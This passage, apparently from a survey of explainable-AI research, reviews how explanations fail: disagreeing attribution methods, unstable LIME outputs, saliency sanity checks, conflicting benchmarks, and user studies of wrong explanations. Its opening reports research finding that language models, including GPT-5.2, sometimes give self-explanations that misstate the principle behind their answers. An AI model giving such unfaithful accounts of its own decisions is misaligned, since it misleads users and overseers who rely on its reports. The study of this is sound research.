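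Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible commentary on a patient's record would help the predictors, even if it didn't describe what the model did. They gave the predictors explanations written by other models that had chosen the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. But this is evidence about behaviour, and an explanation can predict behaviour well without describing the computation behind it.

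Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family, and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Among the larger commercial models, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

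Concealed bias of this kind does not seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two records differed in education as when they did not, and about 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most for the task.

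The 5.8% to 15.1% figures are based on single explanations applied to single new questions, so they are closer to what a user would encounter than ICE's count of configurations. But the predictors were language models, and the questions came from tables. A case also counts only if all five predictors are wrong, so the figures exclude an explanation that misled three of them.

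## Disagreement, instability and insensitivity as signs of failure

The tests described so far compare an explanation with the model's weights, a proof about the model, or the model's output on altered inputs. A user who has only the explanations can still notice when two methods contradict each other, when an explanation changes although nothing relevant has changed, or when it stays the same after the model has changed completely. The user can spot these warning signs without knowing the right answer, but this also limits what the signs can prove.

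### How often methods contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they named different top features (21 people), gave the top features opposite signs (19), ranked them differently (18), or reversed the order of two features of interest, such as salary and credit score (16). They did not count differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of them considered the scores of different methods incomparable.

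Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of $k$ features that methods A and B score highest. Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs in the same order.

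The study applied the measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For a neural network trained on reoffending records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several records. On news sentences, the rank agreement of the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image patches and reached a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared over single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

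Some of these measures are meaningful only when compared with chance. The reoffending data has seven features, and two random choices of five share 71% on average, so high feature agreement there is weak evidence that explanations agree. Rank agreement can exaggerate disagreement. If a new word is added to the top of an 11-word list and the last word drops off, every remaining word moves down one place, and rank agreement with the original list is 0 although the two lists share 10 words.

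Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations from the reoffending model and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. In another 23%, they explained that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and in 32% that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

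Fourteen participants had run into such conflicts in their own work. Half of them followed personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% would measure faithfulness. The 86% whom the paper describes as lacking a principled approach are therefore 12 people.

### What disagreement implies about error rates

Suppose methods A and B both claim to name the one feature that mattered most. For an input $x$, let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be their answers and $t(x)$ the true one. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so

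$$\mathbf 1[a(x)\neq b(x)]\le \mathbf 1[a(x)\neq t(x)]+\mathbf 1[b(x)\neq t(x)]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$d\le e_A+e_B$$

where $d$ is the share of inputs on which the methods differ, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their error rates. If they differ on 40% of inputs, their error rates sum to at least 40%, and at least one method is wrong on 20% or more. The bound doesn't identify the worse method. A could be perfect and B wrong on 40%, or both could be wrong far more often.

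The derivation assumes that both methods are trying to find the same $t(x)$. Take the model $3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 10). The gradients are 3 and 1, so plain gradients put $x_1$ first. Gradient × Input gives 3 and 10, so it puts $x_2$ first. Both are right, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ but $x_2$ contributed more to it. If the two correct answers differ on a share $q$ of inputs, the bound weakens to

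$$e_A+e_B\ge d-q$$

and when $q$ is as large as $d$, it says nothing. The same can happen when one method has an additive target and the other a selective one.

Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured on tabular data is probably of this harmless kind. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. For logistic regression, this pattern follows from algebra alone, because plain gradients are proportional to the weights $w_i$, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero are both proportional to $w_ix_i$. The bound applies in full only to methods that estimate the same quantity, such as Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling.

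Agreement between methods proves even less than disagreement does. When $d=0$, the bound is only that the error rates sum to at least zero, which is always true. In the beer study, LIME and SHAP agreed on "mouthfeel" and "lacing", and both were wrong. Agreement is especially weak evidence when the methods are closely related. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the same kind of regression, so a fault in how they alter the input can make both wrong.

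### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME can give different explanations for the same input because it draws its altered copies at random. Each run fits its formula to a different sample, so the coefficients vary. The limit on the number of features shown makes the variation more visible. If the limit is three and the third and fourth features have almost equal coefficients, a slight change can determine which one the user sees.

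Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded the top three features each time. In their artificial dataset, a decision tree used three of eight features to divide the data into six regions, each with its own three relevant features. LIME's selections varied between runs, and in several regions it mostly picked the features that separated the regions rather than those that mattered within them. For one region, the researchers drew LIME's perturbed copies of the input ten times closer to the original, and LIME then found the locally relevant features.

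This experiment shows two separate faults, sampling noise and too wide a neighbourhood. Using more copies reduces only the noise. However, the "relevant" features come from the rule that generated the data, and the random forest being explained may have learned something else.

LIME was much more consistent elsewhere. It chose the same three words in every run for one newsgroup post. It also consistently selected the same features, including race and age, across 50 runs on a model trained to imitate a commercial reoffending score. Zhang, Song and colleagues call the explanations of the reoffending model trustworthy, partly because they were so consistent. But a method that always named the first column of the table would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency only rules out sampling noise.

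BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, show the noise to the user. They keep the weighted regression of LIME and Kernel SHAP but treat its coefficients as uncertain. The central estimate is the usual score, and a 95% credible interval around it shows the range of plausible values. The number of copies needed for an interval of width $W$ is roughly

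$$N=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}$$

where $s^2$ measures how badly the linear formula fits the model's outputs and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight for closeness. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many copies. The number also varies widely between inputs. For pictures of a handwritten 4, the loosest setting required between 200 and 5,000 additional copies, and stricter ones required up to 20,000.

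Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking whether they contained the score computed from 10,000 copies. Across 13 datasets, the BayesLIME intervals contained that score 91.4% to 97.2% of the time and the BayesSHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%, close to the intended 95%. When the input changed slightly, the new explanations were also 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on credit data.

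However, the score from 10,000 copies is the value that LIME converges to, which may not describe what the model did, so the interval can be narrow even when the score is wrong. BayesLIME also estimates how well the linear formula fits, so users can see when no such formula describes the model near the input, but not whether they chose the right neighbourhood.

### When the input or the model changes too

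If two runs of an explainer on the same model and input give different explanations, the explainer must be the cause. If the input changes, the model may have a different reason for its answer, and a faithful explanation should then change too. For example, a model that returns the larger of two numbers gives 1.0 for both (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), but the first number decides the output in one case and the second number decides it in the other. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in one of the cases.

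In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compare two maps only if the network predicts the same class for both images, which excludes the most obvious legitimate changes. This is stricter than most earlier benchmarks, though it would not exclude the example above. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed and added noise to images from three datasets, and tested four methods on four networks. Their score averages three measures of similarity. SSIM compares the visual structure of two maps, rank correlation compares the order of all their values, and overlap compares their 100 highest values. The table shows the ImageNet results, with rank correlation converted from the paper's 0-to-1 scale back to the usual one, on which 0 means no relationship.

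| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved because its rescaled value is 0.58, but that value corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16.

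Grad-CAM's lead is harder to interpret because the benchmark penalizes some correct explanations. If a picture rotates by 15 degrees, a faithful map should rotate with it, but the benchmark compares the maps pixel by pixel and describes no step that turns them back. This misalignment affects Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth maps less than finely detailed ones. It may also explain why rotations and shifts (average score 0.497) appeared to cause more instability than changes in brightness or noise (0.557).

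The figures for how many pairs kept their predicted class are also inconsistent. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates they give for the five alterations average 41%. They acknowledge that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features.

Retraining changes the model itself, and the explanations can change with it. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used 873,710 electrocardiograms to train ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, varying only the random starting weights. All the networks were accurate. They then applied 12 attribution methods and compared the maps that each method gave for the same heartbeat across the ten networks. The average correlation between maps ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad.

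The low correlations are good evidence against using one network's map to draw conclusions about a heart disease, but they do not prove that the map misrepresents that network. Arends and colleagues count the correlations against the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent networks should get the same attributions. However, two equally accurate networks need not be functionally equivalent, and the researchers note that different starting weights can lead to different, equally valid internal representations.

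### Heatmaps that ignore the model

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights were left. After each step, the new map was compared with the original.

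Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector.

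In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. Both methods multiply by the input values, so the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps even after several blocks of layers had random weights. The maps stayed similar to the originals when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the similarity measure. On SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

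A clear failure is strong evidence, because a map that is the same whatever the weights are cannot reveal anything about them. A pass is much weaker evidence. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent result. SSIM multiplies a term that compares the average values of two maps by a term that compares their patterns. For maps $A$ and $B$, the pattern term is

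$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero. The fraction then has only $c$ on top and is close to zero, so the test concludes that the map changed completely. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this.

Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Let $\phi$ be the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones, so the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after $g$ is randomized. In their example, a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant after they randomized the upper layers. This justifies some similarity between the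 maps, but the argument mostly stops applying once the lower layers are random too. It therefore does little to defend Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even then.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary photographs and pictures of single digits or items of clothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this test, because their maps highlighted the right object and clearly differed from those of a random network. A failure on one task therefore doesn't show that a method is insensitive to the model on every task.

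Failing the weight-randomization check on one network does not show that a method is insensitive to every model's weights. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, applied the check to Integrated Gradients on three chest X-ray classifiers. The correlations between the maps before and after randomization were 0.512, 0.263 and −0.164. They count the first, from DenseNet-121, as a marginal failure. The method and dataset were the same each time, so the result applies to the combination of method and network.

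Zain and colleagues' audit of 1,528 maps shows why a reviewer should not assume a diagnosis is correct because the heatmap looks sensible. When the classifiers predicted the wrong disease, the maps still highlighted abnormal regions more than a chance baseline would. One classifier's maps pointed to the abnormality in 51.4% of the cases in which the classifier missed a finding. When the predictions were correct, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Zain and colleagues present the audit as a warning protocol. The overlap figures measure plausibility, so low overlap could mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier relied on something outside the radiologists' box.

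### When the quality measures disagree

Running several tests may not settle these questions, because the tests often favour different methods. Arends and colleagues also randomized the weights of one network for detecting atrial fibrillation. In a separate test, they replaced the 30% of each electrocardiogram that a method scored highest. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation of the two classes and 0.5 for guessing. A good map should have low values in both tests.

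| Method | Correlation with original map after full randomization | AUROC after replacing the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Stays above zero | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradients | Stays above zero | About 0.65 |
| Gradient × Input | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best in the second test despite an imperfect result in the first, and Grad-CAM did the opposite. Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict on photographs, where Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomization test but clearly better when they blurred the highlighted areas. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A map that traces the outline of the main object may highlight the important pixels even if it barely depends on the weights.

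*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using six measures that included the insertion and deletion curves and the sensitivity of a map to small changes in the image. On average, SmoothGrad ranked first for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but second to last for ViT-Base, a transformer. Grad-CAM ranked first for ViT-Base, and covering parts of the image one at a time ranked first for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Rankings also changed between datasets for the same model. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT scans.

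The measures often conflicted on the same network. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was about twice that of a variant of Integrated Gradients. Averaging such ranks pulls most methods towards the middle, so small differences can change their order. Kowsar and colleagues included a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths, meant as a lower bound, but for CLIP on CT scans it had a better average rank than five of the ten other methods. The benchmark also covers only correctly classified images, so it does not test explanations of mistakes.

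The largest study of conflicting measures is LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 7,560 combinations of 17 explanation methods, 20 quality measures, and several datasets and networks. For each method and setting, the researchers tested whether the ranks from different measures varied less than random ranks would. Across the 14 attribution methods for images, the ranks varied less than random in 44% of settings for the faithfulness measures and 40% for the stability measures. The test found no significant agreement in the remaining settings, but this does not prove that the ranks were random.

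The table shows how three faithfulness measures rank some of the methods on images, from 1 (best) to 17. ROAD is the noisy-replacement test by Rong and colleagues. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10 | 8 | 17 |
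| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 |

A researcher who used only the deletion curve would choose Integrated Gradients over Grad-CAM, but one who used only ROAD would choose Grad-CAM. Both measures remove the highest-scoring pixels, so part of the difference may come from how each one replaces those pixels.

The two benchmarks' results also conflict. Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks, with Grad-CAM and its relatives as one exception. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that rankings do not carry over. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score for two of the three networks in the 2026 study but ranks 11th on insertion in LATEC. The benchmarks use different datasets and networks, and LATEC averages over many of them, so neither ranking can safely be applied to a new model.

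Measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. LATEC's three measures of complexity, meant to show how concise an explanation is, agreed better than chance in every image setting. They rated Grad-CAM's compact maps as more complex than the scattered pixels of Integrated Gradients, because they treat each pixel separately and ignore whether highlighted pixels are adjacent. Klein and colleagues doubt that this matches what people find easy to understand, and recommend either better measures or user studies.

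## What wrong explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation can change how well its readers understand the model, how much they trust it, and how well they make decisions with the model's help. These effects don't necessarily go together. Someone who copies an accurate model decides well without understanding it, and someone who understands a defective model should trust it less. In the 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, most people noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

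Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. A "wrong" explanation can mean one that is unfaithful, contradicts the model's answer, or has nothing to do with the task, depending on the experiment. A careful reader might notice a contradiction, but an unfaithful explanation can look exactly like a faithful one.

### Heatmaps that miss by a known amount

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of understanding. In the study, 200 participants had to predict the decisions of a simulated AI, a task known as forward simulation. In each trial, they saw a curve with a heatmap over it and had to say whether the AI would put the curve in class A or class B.

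Each curve was a random walk of 200 time points, with a 30-point feature added at a random position. The feature was a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look but not the class, so they still had to examine the highlighted part of the curve and work out that a peak meant A.

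Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlight left or right until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. At 70%, the shift was nine time points. They kept the colours, noise and smoothness the same. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness, first in 20 training trials with feedback on the AI's decision and then in 20 test trials without it. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

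| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of .5. Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons before they collected the data, with two tests for each. The first test checks whether accuracy is lower in the group with the worse heatmaps. The second checks whether the data rule out a drop of at least .10 (two extra mistakes in 20 trials). They call a drop meaningful if the first test detects it and the second cannot rule out a drop that large. If the first test detects no drop and the second cannot rule out a drop that large, the comparison is inconclusive.

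| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful drop |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful drop |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful drop |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

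The step from 100% to 85% matters most in practice, because Baer and colleagues consider differences of that size plausible between real explanation methods. Scores varied so widely in both groups that the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. The written answers do not suggest harm at 85%, since slightly more people named the right pattern there than at 100%.

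Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the four averages about as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two steps down to 70% (.066 and .081). At 70%, it was only .044 above guessing, so it could hardly have dropped by another .10 however bad the heatmaps became.

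### Why correct heatmaps were not enough

With fully correct heatmaps, the scores formed two clusters. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right, and the standard deviation of the scores was little more than the .112 expected if everyone had guessed. Misplaced heatmaps therefore mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

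Baer and colleagues cannot explain why so many people failed with correct heatmaps, but the design suggests some reasons. A correct heatmap shows where to look, but the reader still has to find the rule. Six people in this group described only the highlighting when asked about the pattern, so they may never have looked at the curve beneath it. The random walk can also partly hide the peak or valley, so even someone who knew the rule could get some trials wrong. And since the study ran online, some participants may not have tried very hard.

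Some people also predicted the AI well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the rule, while others may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Baer and colleagues generated the curves and the AI's decisions from the same rule instead of using a real model, so the AI was never wrong, and a correct heatmap was right about both the AI and the task. This gave them exact control over the overlap, but real attributions can be wrong in more complicated ways than a shifted highlight. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so the near-chance results at 70% could mean that the heatmaps contained too little usable information or that they drew attention away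 from the right place.

Every heatmap a participant saw in the study by Baer and colleagues was off by the same amount, whereas a user of LIME or SHAP may see mostly sound explanations with a bad one among them. In the beer study, the top word had no effect in roughly 3% to 15% of explanations. That range is the share of explanations that were bad, while the percentages in Baer and colleagues' study measure how far off each explanation was. We therefore cannot infer from their results how a failure rate of 15% would affect a reader's understanding.

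### Birds, buildings and logic puzzles

Three earlier experiments measured how well participants made decisions when they saw the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants only had to get the task right, so they could do well without understanding the AI.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify the species in 12 bird photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. A short test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. About half received a sentence describing the bird, and the rest received the three training pictures that the network's features rated most similar. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about six, and half the explanations in each group of six were correct. A sentence counted as incorrect if it misdescribed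 the species the AI had named, and a set of pictures did if at least two of the three showed a different species.

The non-experts identified only 6% to 8% of the birds on their own, so they depended on the AI. Someone who always copied it would have scored 50%. With correct explanations, the non-experts scored almost as high, 48.8% with sentences and 49.3% with pictures. With incorrect explanations, they scored 42.9% with sentences and 36.7% with pictures, because they rejected more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, non-experts switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often with incorrect pictures than with correct ones. For sentences, the difference was only 3 points and not significant.

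Experts reacted differently when the AI was wrong. Those who had started with the right answer kept it only 29% of the time when all three pictures matched the AI's wrong answer, compared with 57% when at least two pictures showed a species other than the one the AI had named. The "correct" explanation did more harm because it made a wrong answer look well supported. It is also doubtful that the mismatched pictures were unfaithful, since they came from the network's own features and may have accurately shown that those features did not clearly point to the species it named.

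Whether convincing pictures help or harm overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Experts given pictures got about 46% of the birds right on their own. Pictures that matched the AI's answer made them 16 points more likely to accept a correct answer (a borderline significant difference) and 28 points less likely to resist a wrong one. If the experts' own accuracy was the same whether or not the AI was right, the pictures would cause about two more mistakes per 100 birds when the AI is right half the time. But the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI would be right half the time. On all the test images from these bird families, it was right 86% of the time, and at that rate the same reactions would prevent about six mistakes per 100 birds. The calculation is rough, but it shows why results from a study with an artificially bad AI may not carry over to a good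 one.

The second experiment measured what people retain once the AI is gone. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Participants took a test of six images, classified 12 more with or without help from the language model GPT-4o, and then took another six-image test without help. GPT-4o's answers were always right, but for one group the researchers prompted it to give explanations that did not match its answer, such as describing features of Art Deco for an Art Nouveau building.

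| Help during the main task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones (p = .021), though still far better than people without help. The group given wrong explanations also overrode the AI's correct answers most often.

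The evidence for lasting harm is weak. The nine-point gap in the final test has a p-value of .085. Spitzer and colleagues first counted this as support for their hypothesis and later withdrew that reading. Also, only about 2.5 of the nine points arose during the study, since people with wrong explanations improved by 11.2 points between the first and last tests and people with correct explanations by 13.7. The group without help got slightly worse.

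There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations confused people about the styles themselves. Participants described each style in writing, and a language model graded the descriptions. People with wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the answers (p = .046), but not significantly lower than those with correct explanations. Trust was nearly the same with correct explanations (48.8% of the maximum) as with wrong ones (47.1%). On this evidence, a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the difference in people's decisions.

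In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) used explanations that fit the answer but were irrelevant to the problem. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the students had to find the word that did not belong. The AI correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Seven of the AI's answers were correct with a proper explanation, six were correct with a misleading one, and six were wrong.

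When the AI's answer was correct, students solved significantly fewer puzzles with misleading explanations than with proper ones. A student's accuracy picked at random from the proper-explanation condition is higher than one picked from the misleading condition about 79% of the time. Misleading explanations affected weaker students more. However, each puzzle apparently came with only one explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. The order may also have played a role, because nine of the AI's 13 correct answers came in a row at the start to build trust. The study would have been stronger if each puzzle had appeared with a proper explanation for some students and a misleading one for others.

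The bird and puzzle results fit with evidence from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 images with help from an AI whose explanations were heatmaps, text or both. Explanations harmed performance when their correctness did not match the AI's, for example when the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. Text explanations in particular led people to rely on the AI too much.

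The wrong explanations in the first three experiments contradicted facts about birds, buildings or puzzles. None of these experiments was designed to test unfaithful explanations. An explanation can describe a building correctly and still be unfaithful if the model relied on something else in the photograph, but it would have counted as correct in these experiments.

### Faithfulness scores and human performance

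Two large studies looked at whether explanation methods that score well on automatic tests produce better results with users, and did not find that they do. They should if faithful explanations help people.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. The photographs were an even mix of correctly labelled images, mislabelled images, and images altered to fool the network. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label, and most also saw one of four visual aids.

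| Visual aid | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where users did as well with a heatmap that ignores the classifier as they did with Grad-CAM. A separate program makes this heatmap by finding whatever stands out in the picture. Any benefit from Grad-CAM may therefore have come from helping users find the object rather than understand the network. On dog breeds, the similar images made users significantly worse, as did Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the network's score.

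Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common automatic measures correlated poorly with how well people and the AI did together. All three measure how much a heatmap overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. They are measures of plausibility, so this result gives no direct evidence about faithfulness.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is more relevant because it used actual faithfulness measures. In its experiments, 1,150 people studied images along with a network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without heatmaps, so they had to have learned something general. The score is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by that of people who trained without them, averaged over three sessions. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

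| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network relied on the background to tell wolves from huskies, and most heatmaps helped people discover this. All six methods helped a little with the leaves, which were hard for non-experts to classify. No method helped on the ImageNet task, where the network had got half the images wrong. Plain gradients were the worst or joint worst method on the wolves but the best on ImageNet, so a method's success with users depends heavily on the task.

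None of the faithfulness measures predicted when a method would be useful. Colin and colleagues predicted usefulness better with measures of how complex a heatmap is and how hard it is for people to recognize what it highlights. This makes sense, because people can't use even a perfectly faithful heatmap if they can't tell what it shows.

These results do not contradict the experiment with shifted heatmaps. The attribution methods also differ in sharpness, colour and clutter, and any of these differences could hide an effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods' scores were often close together, and such small differences may not have a visible effect. With only six methods per task, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The scores are also unreliable, as the conflicts between perturbation tests show. A study can fail to find a link because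 faithfulness doesn't matter to users or because the measure doesn't capture it, and these two studies cannot show which.

### Can readers notice a bad explanation?

Wrong explanations would do less harm if people could recognize them. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had labelled positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding those with the highest scores. For each review, participants said whether the highlighted words strongly supported the label.

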